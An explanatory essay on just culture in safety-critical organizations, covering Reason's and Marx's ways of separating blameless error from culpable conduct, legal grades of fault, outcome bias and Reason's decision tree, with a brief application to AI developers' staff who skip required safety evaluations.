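# Just culture and the line between blameless error and culpable conduct

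## What a just culture is and why organizations want one

A just culture is an organization's shared, trusted practice for separating acceptable from unacceptable conduct after something goes wrong. Aviation safety specialists developed the idea in the 1990s, hospitals adopted it in the 2000s, and European aviation law now defines it. A just culture deals with unsafe acts, which are errors or rule violations that contribute or could contribute to harm. When a nurse gives the wrong dose or a mechanic leaves a bolt loose, the employer has to decide whether to discipline the person, retrain them, or leave them alone and change the equipment or the schedule. Other staff watch that decision closely because they infer from it what will happen if they report their own errors.

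When an employer punishes every unsafe act, employees soon stop reporting them. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, gives a hospital example in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), a primer for health care executives. A technician is drawing a patient's blood early in the morning. The bright lights bother the patient, so the technician quickly turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although she knows the procedure requires labeling at the bedside. A nurse puts down an unlabeled tube nearby. The technician mistakes it for one of hers and labels it with the patient's details, and the patient later has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. Marx asks what the technician would have told investigators if she had expected discipline for breaking the labeling rule. She might well have said that she followed the procedure exactly and didn't know how the mix-up happened.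 The hospital would then never learn that its staff label tubes away from the bedside, which is what it most needs to know to prevent another mix-up.

Forgiving everything fails too. James Reason (1938–2025), the British psychologist who set out the first full theory of a just culture, explained why in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), a chapter of his book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. A few unsafe acts, such as sabotage and reckless rule-breaking, are egregious, and staff would find a blanket amnesty for them neither credible nor fair. Front-line workers usually know who the habitual rule-benders are. Watching them escape consequences day after day lowers morale and discredits the disciplinary system, and the people a reckless colleague is most likely to hurt are often on the same shift. Reason cites no study for this. He also didn't expect punishment to do much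 to reform offenders. According to his summary of the psychology, delayed punishment generally fails to improve behavior and breeds resentment, including among people who fear they could be next. He supports sanctions mostly because they protect colleagues and show them where the boundary lies, which works only if those colleagues agree that the person deserved to be punished.

### Reason's definition and the parts of a safety culture

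Reason defined a just culture as "an atmosphere of trust" in which people are encouraged, and even rewarded, for supplying essential safety information. They must also be clear about which conduct the organization will and will not accept. Trust depends on this clarity, because a worker who cannot predict how the company will judge an act has little incentive to admit to it. Reason thought a wholly just culture was almost certainly unattainable, but he believed an organization could reach the point where most of its members expect fair treatment most of the time.

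In his scheme, a just culture is one of four parts of a safety culture, along with a reporting culture, a learning culture and a flexible culture. Together they produce an "informed culture", in which the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of the human, technical, organizational and environmental factors that determine its safety.

Most of these parts depend on one another in a definite order. Managers cannot remove a hazard they have never heard of, and in a period without accidents much of the warning comes from near misses and small failures, which front-line staff see first. A company therefore needs a reporting culture, in which people are prepared to report their errors and near misses. They may stay quiet because reports take time, because management may do nothing with them, or because most people would prefer to forget an embarrassing error. Reason ranked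 lack of trust above all of these, because potential reporters worry about getting themselves or their colleagues into trouble. A just culture supplies that trust, and once reports arrive, the organization needs a learning culture, meaning the willingness and competence to draw the right conclusions and the will to carry out major reforms. A flexible culture, which is the ability to hand control to the experts on the spot in an emergency and restore the normal hierarchy afterwards, is somewhat separate from this sequence.

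Reason (2000), in *Human error*, an article for doctors, held that the Soviet Union's complete lack of a reporting culture contributed crucially to the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. This is an extreme case, and a single disaster is weak evidence for a general rule. The plant's operators also switched off one safety system after another, in breach of procedures.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

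To judge whether an unsafe act is culpable, an organization first has to know what kind of act it was. Reason sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. His interest in the subject began in the early 1970s, when he was making tea and his cat howled for food. He opened a tin of cat food and spooned some of it into the teapot, a story retold in *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*. This was a slip, an action that does not go as the person intended because of inattention. A lapse is caused by forgetting, as when someone resolves to post a letter on the way to work and arrives with it still in their bag.

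A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows a wrong plan or belief. For example, a traveler might arrive at the station on time for a train that no longer runs. James Reason considered mistakes much harder to detect than slips, because they can go unnoticed for long periods and people may disagree even afterwards about what the right plan would have been.

A violation is a departure from a rule or procedure, usually deliberate and usually without any wish to cause harm. An example is driving over the speed limit to reach an appointment on time. Driving at the same speed can also be an error. In a 2007 interview on the American patient-safety site PSNet, *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, Marx uses the driver who creeps over the limit without noticing as an example of plain human error.

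Working conditions make each kind of act more or less likely. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), points out that slips and lapses occur in familiar tasks that skilled people perform without much conscious attention. More training will not eliminate them, though better design can make them rarer and less harmful. Mistakes tend to occur when the situation is new or the training is poor, and people fall back on rules they remember from similar situations. Violations often come from badly designed tasks, unworkable rules, peer pressure or incomplete understanding. Time pressure, distraction and heavy workload make failure in general more likely. HSE also warns that observers often take a mistake for a violation when the person never learned the safe procedure.

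To show why violations appeal to the people who commit them, Reason borrowed a balance sheet from the German psychologist Petra Klumb. It lists what people expect to gain (an easier way of working, time saved, a deadline met) and what they might lose (an accident, a sanction, a job). The gains are immediate and nearly certain, while accidents are rare, so Reason doubted that punishing the few violators whom managers catch would change much. He preferred procedures that describe the quickest and most efficient way of doing the job, so that people gain by complying.

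Workplace conditions usually result from decisions that designers, procedure writers and senior managers made far from the scene. Reason called the results latent conditions, which can lie dormant for years before they contribute to an accident. They reach the front line as time pressure, understaffing, fatigue, inadequate equipment or procedures that nobody can follow. When bad procedures, training, tools or working conditions are the main cause of an error or violation, the act counts as system-induced. Disciplining the individual then leaves the cause in place for whoever does the job next. Reason compared unsafe acts to mosquitoes, which keep coming, however many one swats, until someone drains the swamp where they breed.

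Reason believed that the great majority of unsafe acts deserve no blame, which is why he treated punishment as the exception. In 1997 he estimated from experience that the share was perhaps 90 percent or more, and in 2000 he cited Marx's work on aircraft maintenance for a similar figure. Any such estimate depends on where the people judging the acts draw the line between blameless and culpable, so it can't be used to decide where that line belongs.

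### How a just culture differs from a no-blame culture

Under a no-blame policy, nobody who reports an unsafe act is disciplined for it, whereas a just culture keeps sanctions for some conduct. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety events in civil aviation, defines a just culture as one that does not punish front-line operators or other persons for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but that does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". (Marx treats gross negligence as another name for recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk.) *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), an issue of HindSight, the magazine of the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, includes a manifesto that proposes almost the same wording for every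 industry.

Read literally, the phrase "wilful violations" would cover the technician who labeled her tubes at the nurses' station, because HSE describes workplace violations as intentional but usually well meant. The regulation's preamble is narrower. It would protect people from any prejudice on the basis of what they report, except in two cases. One is wilful misconduct. The other is a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The technician saw no significant risk in what she did, and her conduct falls far short of that standard. An employer that copies the short definition into its staff handbook without the preamble could punish far more people than the preamble would allow. A later European Commission review credited the regulation with an increase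 in reports but noted difficulties in implementing it, especially the provisions on just culture.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) drew the line elsewhere. Reason quotes its terms for pilots who reported their own violations to a confidential system run by NASA. The FAA could still find that a pilot had committed a violation, but it imposed no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years and filed the report within ten days. These terms didn't protect a deliberate shortcut, even a well-meant one, so the technician would have had good reason to keep quiet.

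Both arrangements still assume that some people deserve punishment and aim to punish only them. *Improving responses to safety incidents*, a 2022 article on justice in patient safety, observes that such limits on blame are compatible with retribution in key respects, though readers often think they reject it. Reason and Marx work from the assumption that some people deserve punishment. Reason uses a decision tree to grade unsafe acts. Marx distinguishes human error, reckless behavior and "at-risk behavior," in which a person makes a choice that adds risk but doesn't recognize the risk or wrongly believes it is justified.

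Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist at Griffith University who has also flown airliners, favors a restorative response to harm over a retributive one in *Restorative Just Culture* (4th ed., 2025). He starts with the people who were harmed and asks what they need and who must provide it, rather than what punishment someone deserves. His *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (2024) counts the person who made the error among those who may need help.

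### Safety evaluations and the question for AI developers

AI developers now have their own safety procedures, which their staff can break. A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behavior, and company rules often require one before release. Testers might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or speed up AI research. A safety framework is a developer's written set of commitments about which tests and safeguards must come before each kind of release.

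*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes how developers' safety frameworks usually work. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could enable severe harm. It commits to evaluating whether a model is approaching the threshold, and to having stronger security and safeguards in place if it is. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR quotes, prohibits deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Most of the frameworks also set conditions for halting a release.

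METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), written by independent experts, found that the number had more than doubled that year, though it described implementation as sometimes mixed. Nine of the twelve frameworks specify when or how often evaluations must take place. Under the other three, an engineer who postpones a test may have broken no written rule. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a skipped test there may breach the law as well as company policy.

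Evaluations also take time, which is short before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, includes realistic testing timelines among the things to consider when planning evaluations (*Frontier Capability Assessments*, 2025). An AI developer has to decide how to treat staff who skip a safety evaluation under launch pressure. Suppose a model is released with one required result missing. The engineer responsible may have forgotten to start the test (a lapse), believed that results from an earlier version of the model were enough (a mistake), or known the rule and released the model anyway because the date was fixed (a violation). In all three cases, the records have the same gap, and someone more senior chose the launch date and decided how many days to leave for testing.

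## Degrees of fault, and whether the outcome should count

Lawyers grade fault mainly by what a person wanted and knew at the time of the act, and both Reason and Marx borrowed from them. The standard American scale is in the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state criminal law. The institute adopted it in 1962, and it influenced 34 state codes over the next two decades. Under the code, a person causes a result purposely if causing it is their conscious aim, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they are unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from the standard that a law-abiding or reasonable person would observe in the same situation.

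Ordinary civil negligence has a lower threshold. Marx explains that in most American states, health care providers are negligent if they fail to exercise the skill, care and learning expected of a reasonably prudent colleague. A physician who writes 100 mg on a prescription when he means 10 mg is negligent by that standard, because he should have noticed the error. An employer that forbids "negligence" without specifying which kind may therefore have forbidden simple slips.

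### Testing the boundaries

An example from LawShelf, a legal education site, illustrates the higher levels of fault. A woman plants a bomb on the plane her ex-husband is due to take. She doesn't know when the flight leaves, so she sets the timer for seven in the morning, and the explosion kills a baggage handler who is still loading luggage. She killed him recklessly, because she took a substantial risk of killing someone but could not be certain that he would die. If the bomb had exploded in flight, she would have killed her ex-husband purposely (assuming he was the target) and the other passengers knowingly. She did not want to kill them, but she could be practically certain that they would die.

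Few workplace cases get that far, and most disputes are about whether the person saw the risk, which separates recklessness from negligence. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason imagines someone who points a gun at another person, believing it to be unloaded, and pulls the trigger. If any reasonable person would have realized that the gun might be loaded, the shooter is negligent with regard to the circumstance, even if the gun turns out to be empty. If it is loaded and the other person dies, the shooter is also negligent with regard to the consequence. A shooter who suspects that the gun is loaded and fires anyway is reckless. An actor who fires a stage gun moments after watching a competent armorer check it may not be at fault at all.

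The reckless shooter and the negligent one would look the same on film. An investigator has to infer what the shooter believed from other evidence, such as who loaded the gun and when, and the shooter has an obvious reason to say he thought it was empty. Deliberately not checking the gun wouldn't help him much, because someone who suspects that a gun is loaded is already aware of the risk. Under the code, awareness that a fact is highly probable also counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes otherwise.

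Marx describes a hospital technologist who behaved like the reckless shooter. Procedure required two people to review the patient and unit information before blood was issued. The only other person available was her supervisor, whom she disliked and avoided speaking to, so she skipped the second review and forged an absent colleague's initials. She issued the correct unit and nobody was hurt. Marx still judges her reckless, because the risk was significant and she probably knew it. The technician who labeled her tubes at the nurses' station also broke a rule on purpose, but she saw no significant risk.

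The American Law Institute built a similar distinction into its code, which considers a person's state of mind separately for each element of an offense and grades the offense by the least culpable of those states. The explanatory notes give the example of someone who kills on purpose because he negligently believes he must do so to save his own life. Such a person is liable as a negligent killer. By the same reasoning, a worker who deliberately breaks a procedure but fails to notice the danger is negligent about the harm, so proving that the violation was deliberate does not by itself prove recklessness.

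### Why the risk must be unjustifiable

Surgeons performing dangerous operations, people who operate aircraft and promoters of circus tightrope acts all foresee that they might cause a death. According to Smith and Hogan's criminal law textbook, which Reason quotes in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, they are reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. Whether it is justifiable depends on the social value of the activity as well as the probability of harm. If foreseeing the risk were enough for recklessness, every hazardous occupation would be reckless, and the best-trained workers would be the most culpable because they foresee the most dangers.

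The condition applies to the particular risk a person takes. Suppose the surgeon skips the final instrument count to save a few minutes. The value of the surgery can justify the risks of operating, but the only benefit of skipping the count is the time saved. If the surgeon sincerely thought the shortcut worthwhile, Marx would call it at-risk behavior rather than recklessness.

### Punishing people who did not see the risk

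On March 25, 2022, a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a former nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She had given a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative, and Murphey died. *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), a special report from the Florida hospital system UF Health, protested that Vaught was human rather than reckless. The jury had acquitted her of reckless homicide, so the hospital system and the court disagreed about whether negligence deserves punishment.

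Marx quotes both sides of that dispute. The legal scholars Robinson and Grall argue that people who act purposely, knowingly or recklessly are aware of the harm they may do, so they can be blamed and deterred. A negligent person is unaware of it, and so is "arguably neither blameworthy nor deterrable". The opposing passage, which Marx credits to the notes on the Model Penal Code, calls this kind of argument an oversimplification. People who know they may be punished for inadvertently creating a risk have "an additional motive to take care before acting", and they may use their faculties and experience to judge what could go wrong. The passage claims only that the threat of punishment works to some extent.

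Much of the disagreement is about timing. The threat of punishment can influence people when they decide whether to check for a danger, but not at the moment they fail to notice it. A gun owner who fears prosecution may get into the habit of opening the chamber, whereas the physician who wrote an extra zero never made a decision about whether to check. Punishing negligence is therefore most useful when someone passed up a precaution, and least useful when their attention failed during a routine task.

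Philosophers also dispute the claim that unaware people are blameless. Antill, in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, contrasts the code's four levels with a view widespread among contemporary philosophers, that culpability depends on how well a person's reasoning responds to reasons. On that view, ignorance need not be an excuse. Someone who overlooks a danger because he doesn't care enough about other people to look could deserve blame. That description hardly fits another technologist in Marx's primer, who went to fetch blood that a patient had donated for their own use. A colleague interrupted her with a question, and afterwards she remembered the blood type but took ordinary donor units. Marx classes this as negligence as well as human error, so "negligence" covers people who differ a good deal in how much blame they deserve.

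An employer also has to weigh any gain in care from punishment against the reports it loses when staff fear being punished. Marx cited Lucian Leape of Harvard, who told a congressional subcommittee that hospital reporting systems picked up only 2 to 3 percent of major errors. Marx thought experience in other industries supported letting negligent staff report without being punished, and he pointed to "tremendous reductions" in adverse events in aviation and industrial safety programs. He cited no study there, and the same programs also rewarded safe behavior, so protecting reporters may not explain the whole reduction. By his account, most corporate disciplinary systems in 2001 still allowed punishment for negligence.

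### Whether high stakes raise the standard

In September 1975 a Vickers Viscount airliner came down much too sharply at Guernsey on a fine day. It bounced about ten feet and landed again so hard that the structure above the nose wheel collapsed. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the aircraft was a complete loss, and the airline dismissed the pilot, Captain Taylor. In *Alidair Ltd v Taylor* (1977; Reason gives 1978), Lord Denning and two other Court of Appeal judges upheld the dismissal.

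According to *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Denning ruled that some activities demand so much skill, and the smallest departure from the standard can have such serious consequences, that a single failure is enough to justify dismissal. (A 2017 briefing by the law firm Watson Farley & Williams, *Can a Single Act of Negligence Amount to Gross Misconduct?*, attributes the words to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, whose decision Denning's court was reviewing.) Reason called this a "hang them all" judgment. He objected that it ignored how common error is, the conditions that promote it and the different psychological origins of different failures. All pilots and control-room operators are fallible and will fall short of such a standard at some point, so the ruling, taken to its logical conclusion, would have them all fired.

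Reason's conclusion goes further than the ruling, which permits an employer to dismiss someone after one failure but doesn't require it. The case was also about competence more than punishment. The airline's board of inquiry blamed the landing on a lack of flying knowledge, and two or three of Taylor's colleagues had raised concerns about his handling of aircraft the month before. Denning held that the employer needed only an honest belief, on reasonable grounds, that the employee was incompetent. The same court later narrowed the rule in a case summarized in Brightmine's *Inner London Education Authority v Lloyd* (1981). It refused to treat a probationary teacher like an airline pilot, because Alidair had involved the safety of a large number of people.

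Even so, one bad landing is weak evidence of incompetence, because competent pilots make bad landings too. The airline had promoted Taylor to captain only five months earlier, and its managers knew about his colleagues' concerns. *The dismissal of a pilot for poor airmanship* (1977), an article published by the Royal Aeronautical Society, argues generally that licensing and regular competency checks offer every opportunity to reject unsuitable pilots and correct later shortcomings. Flying described as poor airmanship may therefore have causes beyond the pilot.

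High stakes justify demanding more care beforehand. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a planeload of passengers calls for precautions that the same chance of scratching a wing does not. But high stakes don't make a moment's inattention any more deliberate. The employer also has to do more when the stakes are high. Marx advises designing any high-risk system so that a single human error cannot lead directly to catastrophe, and an airline or hospital that relies on one person never making a mistake has itself neglected a precaution.

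Courts have also expected more of senior staff. Watson Farley & Williams describe the case of Mr. Adesokan, a regional operations manager who had worked for the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's for 26 years. He discovered that a human resources manager had emailed five store managers, telling them to seek staff survey feedback only from their most enthusiastic colleagues. Adesokan asked the HR manager to clarify what he meant but never checked that he had. Sainsbury's dismissed Adesokan for gross negligence. The Court of Appeal sided with the company because of Adesokan's seniority and the importance of the survey, although the email had made no difference to the region's scores.

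### Whether the outcome should count

Adesokan lost his job over a failure that did no measurable harm. More often, people react strongly to harm and barely notice the same conduct when it causes none. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of 1976 papers. Nagel started from the principle that nobody deserves blame for what is beyond their control, and pointed out that ordinary judgments often conflict with it. A truck driver who neglects to have his brakes checked may drive for months without incident, and would blame himself only slightly if he thought about it. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for a death. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he had no control over whether the child appeared.

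Luck influences a person's temperament and the situations they face, as well as the outcomes of their actions. Nagel thought that if people discounted everything beyond a person's control, almost nothing would be left to judge, so he didn't conclude that they should stop counting outcomes. Williams concentrated on how the driver feels. Even a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander does not, which Williams called agent-regret, and people would think less of the driver if he shrugged it off. Agent-regret may well lead him to apologize or try to make amends, but it gives his employer no reason to discipline him.

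Outcome bias is the tendency to give a result too much weight when judging the decision that led to it. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three fictional hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation into each. The researchers varied only whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. On a five-point scale, the average rating of how responsible the staff were rose from 2.99 for little or no harm to 3.25 for a death. The proportion of participants who recommended something punitive rose from 25 to 34 percent among the public and from 13 to 25 percent among healthcare staff. It also rose from 15 to 24 percent among the 41 participants with expertise in patient safety, though that is a difference of only four people.

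These effects are fairly small. The participants also volunteered through Twitter and judged the incidents alone, whereas hospitals often use teams for the most serious cases. The outcome had a larger effect on how important participants thought it was to investigate, raising their rating from 4.09 to 4.73. Lea and colleagues point out that the opportunity to learn was the same in every version. An organization whose managers react like the participants will investigate its deaths thoroughly and pay less attention to near misses with the same causes.

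Calling this pattern a bias assumes that outcomes should count for less. When nobody knows how dangerous a shortcut is, a death is useful evidence because it suggests that the shortcut was more dangerous than people thought. That explanation is less convincing here, since every participant read the same account of the causes. The participants may have reasoned badly, or they may have shared the intuition behind Nagel's example, that killing someone is worse than nearly killing them. A survey can't show whether that intuition is correct.

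Parkland Hospital in Dallas once weighed the outcome heavily when it scored nurses' medication errors. Marx describes the scheme, which the hospital had only recently dropped by 2001. A nurse received points for the type of error, from 1 for the wrong time to 5 for the wrong medication. The method of administration added between 2 points (topical) and 6 (epidural), and the class of drug added between 1 (antacids) and 6 (blood solutions). The hospital then added points for what happened to the patient. A nurse who gave the wrong blood product by epidural would score 5 + 6 + 6 = 17 before the outcome points were added.

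| What happened to the patient | Outcome points | Total | Consequence for the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 5 | 22 | Written warning |
| Moderate injury | 15 | 32 | Written warning |
| Severe injury | 25 | 42 | Mandatory remedial medication review |
| Death | 70 | 87 | Possible termination for gross negligence |

The nurse has done the same thing in every row. Seventeen was also the highest score available for the error itself, so unless the patient died, no single error could earn more than 42 points. Termination became possible above 55. The lowest score for an error was 4, which a death would turn into 74. On a first error, then, a nurse risked termination if the patient died and not otherwise, however minor or serious the error was. (Points accumulated, so a series of lesser errors could also reach the threshold.)

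The hospital called its grounds for firing "gross negligence", Marx's term for recklessness, but the points did not depend on what the nurse knew. Marx observes that an intoxicated nurse who got lucky might receive only 10 to 20 points, while a well-meaning nurse whose patient died could be fired. The technologist who forged her colleague's initials would have received no points under such a scheme, because she issued the right blood.

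Outcome-based discipline could still deter risky conduct, which causes harm more often and so is punished more often, if people in a hurry gave proper weight to rare disasters. Reason doubted that they do. A shortcut that has not yet hurt anyone can also become normal practice. Marx reports that at one American airline, more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, and that most of these violations had become the norm without the workforce realizing how much risk they added. An AI developer that judged by outcomes would excuse an engineer for skipping a safety evaluation whenever the model turned out to be harmless, although the engineer could not have known that without the evaluation.

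Marx accepts that outcomes sometimes have to count in criminal law. He argues that people who decide to cause harm deserve more punishment the more harm they intend. His example is a drunk driver, who faces a far heavier penalty for killing someone than for damaging property. The example doesn't fit the argument very well, because the driver decided to drink and drive but didn't intend to kill anyone.

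The amount of harm is much more clearly relevant to compensating the victim than to disciplining the person responsible, and Marx wants employers to keep the two apart. American civil courts combine compensation and punishment, but they generally require a negligent person only to pay for the damage and reserve punitive damages for recklessness. New Zealand separates them more completely, with a government scheme that compensates patients for medical mistakes, much as workers' compensation covers injured employees in the United States, and criminal courts that deal with reckless practitioners.

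## Reason's decision tree for unsafe acts

Reason turned these grades of fault into a flowchart that an employer can follow after an accident. The decision tree in *Engineering a Safety Culture* has nine yes-or-no questions and nine verdicts, ranging from sabotage to blameless error. Reason borrowed the criminal-law principle that a crime normally requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act, so the key questions are about intention, and none is about how badly anyone was hurt. An accident usually involves several unsafe acts, often by different people. The investigator takes each act through the tree separately, so one person can receive two different verdicts.

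### Intentions, drugs and alcohol

The investigator first asks whether the person acted as they intended and, if so, whether they intended the consequences. Someone who intended both, such as a worker who wrecks a machine to stop production, has committed sabotage or another kind of malevolent damage. Reason thought such cases were probably crimes and beyond what an employer could handle internally. The investigator asks the next question about everyone else, including people whose actions went wrong through a slip or lapse and people who acted as they meant to but didn't intend the result.

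The investigator then asks whether the person was under the influence of alcohol or a drug known to impair performance. People usually take such substances voluntarily, so a yes suggests a high level of culpability. The verdict is "substance abuse with mitigation" if the person was treating a medical condition, which reduces culpability, and "substance abuse without mitigation" otherwise.

Reason's example is the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending toward Nairobi. An air traffic controller said "seven five zero zero", but the co-pilot heard "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet. Nairobi's airfield is unusually high, and 5,000 feet was about 300 feet below it. When the plane came out of the cloud, the crew saw the ground little more than 200 feet beneath them, and the captain reacted quickly enough to prevent a crash. The co-pilot had picked up a large tapeworm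 on holiday in India and was dosing himself with unauthorized drugs that could cause drowsiness and nausea. Reason called this "clearly reprehensible" but less blameworthy than taking drugs for recreation, and he put it under substance abuse with mitigation. (He dates the incident to 1975, the year of the investigators' report. It happened on September 3, 1974, according to the British government's page for that report, *14/1975 Boeing 747-136, G-AWNJ, 3 September 1974* (2014).)

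The investigator doesn't have to establish that the drug caused the error. The two instructions sound alike, and an alert pilot might have misheard them too. Even if the drug made no difference on that flight, the co-pilot would get the same verdict, because the substance question comes before any comparison with other pilots. The verdict makes more sense as a judgment on his choice to fly while taking the drug than on his mishearing the controller, which he didn't choose.

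### Violations and the procedures behind them

If drugs and alcohol played no part, the investigator asks whether the person was knowingly violating safe operating procedures. When the unsafe act was a slip or lapse, this question applies to whatever the person was doing at the time. For example, a mechanic might climb onto an engine without the required work stand to save a few minutes, then drop a wrench into it. He didn't mean to drop the wrench, but he knew he was breaking the procedure. Reason considers such an error more culpable than an ordinary slip because the mechanic should have realized that breaking procedures makes errors more likely and their consequences worse.

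Some shortcuts become so habitual that people no longer decide to take them. Reason mentions these as an exception to his rule that a violation involves a conscious decision, but he doesn't say which branch they belong on. An investigator who reads "knowingly" strictly would treat them as errors.

For a knowing violation, the investigator checks whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they failed any of these tests, the investigator classes the violation as system-induced. Reason also calls such violations "necessary", because the worker could not have done the job by following the rules. He suggests that a jury of the person's peers might decide whether the procedure suited the situation. Peers know how the work is actually done, and a manager who wrote or approved the procedure has an interest in finding no fault with it.

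If the procedures were good, the verdict is a "possible reckless violation". Reason says that the question of legal recklessness then arises, but the tree has no further question to settle it, so the investigator never asks whether the person saw the risk. In Marx's primer, the technician who labeled her tubes at the nurses' station and the technologist who forged a colleague's initials both knowingly broke a procedure. If both procedures were workable, the two women therefore get the same verdict under Reason's tree, although Marx judged only the technologist reckless.

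### Errors, training and past record

The substitution test applies to people who were not knowingly breaking a procedure. The investigator asks whether a comparable colleague in the same situation would probably have acted the same way, and Reason again suggests putting the question to a jury of peers. If they say no, the investigator looks for deficiencies in the person's training, selection or experience. If one of these led to the error, the error is system-induced and largely blameless. Otherwise it is a "possible negligent error", and the employer again has to decide whether it was in fact negligent.

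A technician's wiring error in a signal box contributed significantly to the 1988 Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. According to Reason, the technician would fail the substitution test. He had largely taught himself the job and had picked up bad working practices because nobody trained or supervised him adequately. He was also hardworking and highly motivated, and the official inquiry found that the underlying problems lay with the system. Reason therefore classes his act as a system-induced error. An investigator who stopped at the substitution test would have found only that a better-trained technician would have wired the box correctly, and might have called him negligent.

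The last question, asked only about people who pass the substitution test, is whether they have a history of unsafe acts. If they do, the verdict is "blameless error but corrective training or counselling indicated", and if not, it is "blameless error". Reason points out that people differ widely and consistently in how often they make everyday slips and lapses. A bad record doesn't make the latest slip more culpable, but an unusually absent-minded person may be unsuited to a job such as flying a plane. Reason suggests that the employer might gently propose a different job within the company.

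### Where Reason draws the line

Reason arranged the nine verdicts in order of diminishing culpability and divided them into three groups.

| Reason's judgment | Verdicts, from most to least culpable |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Sabotage; substance abuse without mitigation |
| Grey area | Substance abuse with mitigation; possible reckless violation; system-induced violation; possible negligent error |
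| Blameless, unless there are aggravating factors | System-induced error; blameless error with training or counseling; blameless error |

Reason wanted very severe sanctions for the unacceptable acts, possibly from the courts, and "careful judgement" in the grey area. The tree therefore draws a firm line only around sabotage and drunkenness, which most employers can recognize without it. It leaves the much harder case, someone who knowingly breaks a good procedure, in the grey area.

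Reason's ranking of system-induced violations is also odd. He says the problem in these cases lies more with the system than with the individual, yet he ranks a worker who breaks an unworkable rule to get the job done as more culpable than one who makes a possibly negligent error. He may have had doubts about this, because he drew a dotted arrow from system-induced violations to the substitution test, which he thought "clearly has a part to play" in judging them.

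Where system-induced violations fall in the table affects Reason's estimate, based only on "experience", that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. The estimate covers only the bottom group. Marx reported that more than half of maintenance mishaps at one American airline involved a knowing violation. That is hard to reconcile with Reason's estimate, because every knowing violation falls in the grey area or above. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since a mishap can include several unsafe acts, most of which may be innocent, and mechanics may take a routine shortcut without thinking about it. But they are much easier to reconcile if system-induced violations count as blameless.

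Reason acknowledges another limit of the tree, which is that it assumes the act has already contributed to an accident or a serious near miss. If ten mechanics take the same shortcut and one of them causes a crash, the employer takes only that mechanic through the tree. The technologist who forged the initials would never face the questions, because she issued the right blood. Luck therefore affects who is assessed, though not how they answer the questions. An AI developer would need to drop this assumption before using the tree on an engineer who skipped a safety evaluation, because the omission might never lead to an accident.

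### Whether to punish the few

Reason left the choice of sanctions to each organization, but he summarized what psychologists knew about changing people's behavior at work. He first remarked that much of the research on reward and punishment involved white rats and was not especially relevant.

| | Immediate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Positive effects | Doubtful effects |
| Punishment | Doubtful effects | Negative effects |

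"Doubtful" means that opposing forces make the result uncertain. Rewards are the most powerful way to change behavior, but only if they come close in time and place to the behavior the employer wants. Reason himself calls the table a great simplification, and he cites only one source for it, a 1995 article on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when working in a group.

If the table is right, delayed punishment has the worst effects of the four. But a fair employer can punish only after a delay, because an investigator needs time to interview the worker, read the procedures and consult a jury of peers. An employer who skipped the investigation could punish faster, but would punish many blameless people.

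Reason defends punishment mainly as a way to protect the offender's colleagues, and he adds that it helps persuade staff that the organization is just. "Severe sanctions for the few can protect the innocence of the many," he writes. The argument about protecting colleagues supports dismissal better than a fine or suspension, because a reckless worker who returns after two weeks is as dangerous to them as before. It also applies mainly to repeat offenders, whom Reason calls "cowboys" and habitual rule-benders. But his decision tree has no question about the past record of someone who knowingly broke a good procedure. Only people who have passed the substitution test reach the question about history, and the worst result for them is counseling. An employer that accepts his case for punishment would have to check a rule-breaker's record separately.

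### Versions that sort violations by motive

Network Rail, which owns and maintains Britain's railway infrastructure, reorganized the tree into four tests. *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (Parlett, 2013) lists them in order as deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history. In the deliberate harm test, investigators ask whether the action was deliberate and, if so, whether it was well intentioned. A deliberate action without good intentions counts as sabotage, malicious intention or "reckless contravention for personal benefit". In the foresight test, they ask whether the person knew the procedures and whether those procedures were clear and workable. If so, a deliberate, well-intentioned departure is a "contravention", and an unintended one is a slip or lapse. If the procedures were unclear or unworkable, investigators consider a "mistake caused by system" and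 go on to the substitution test.

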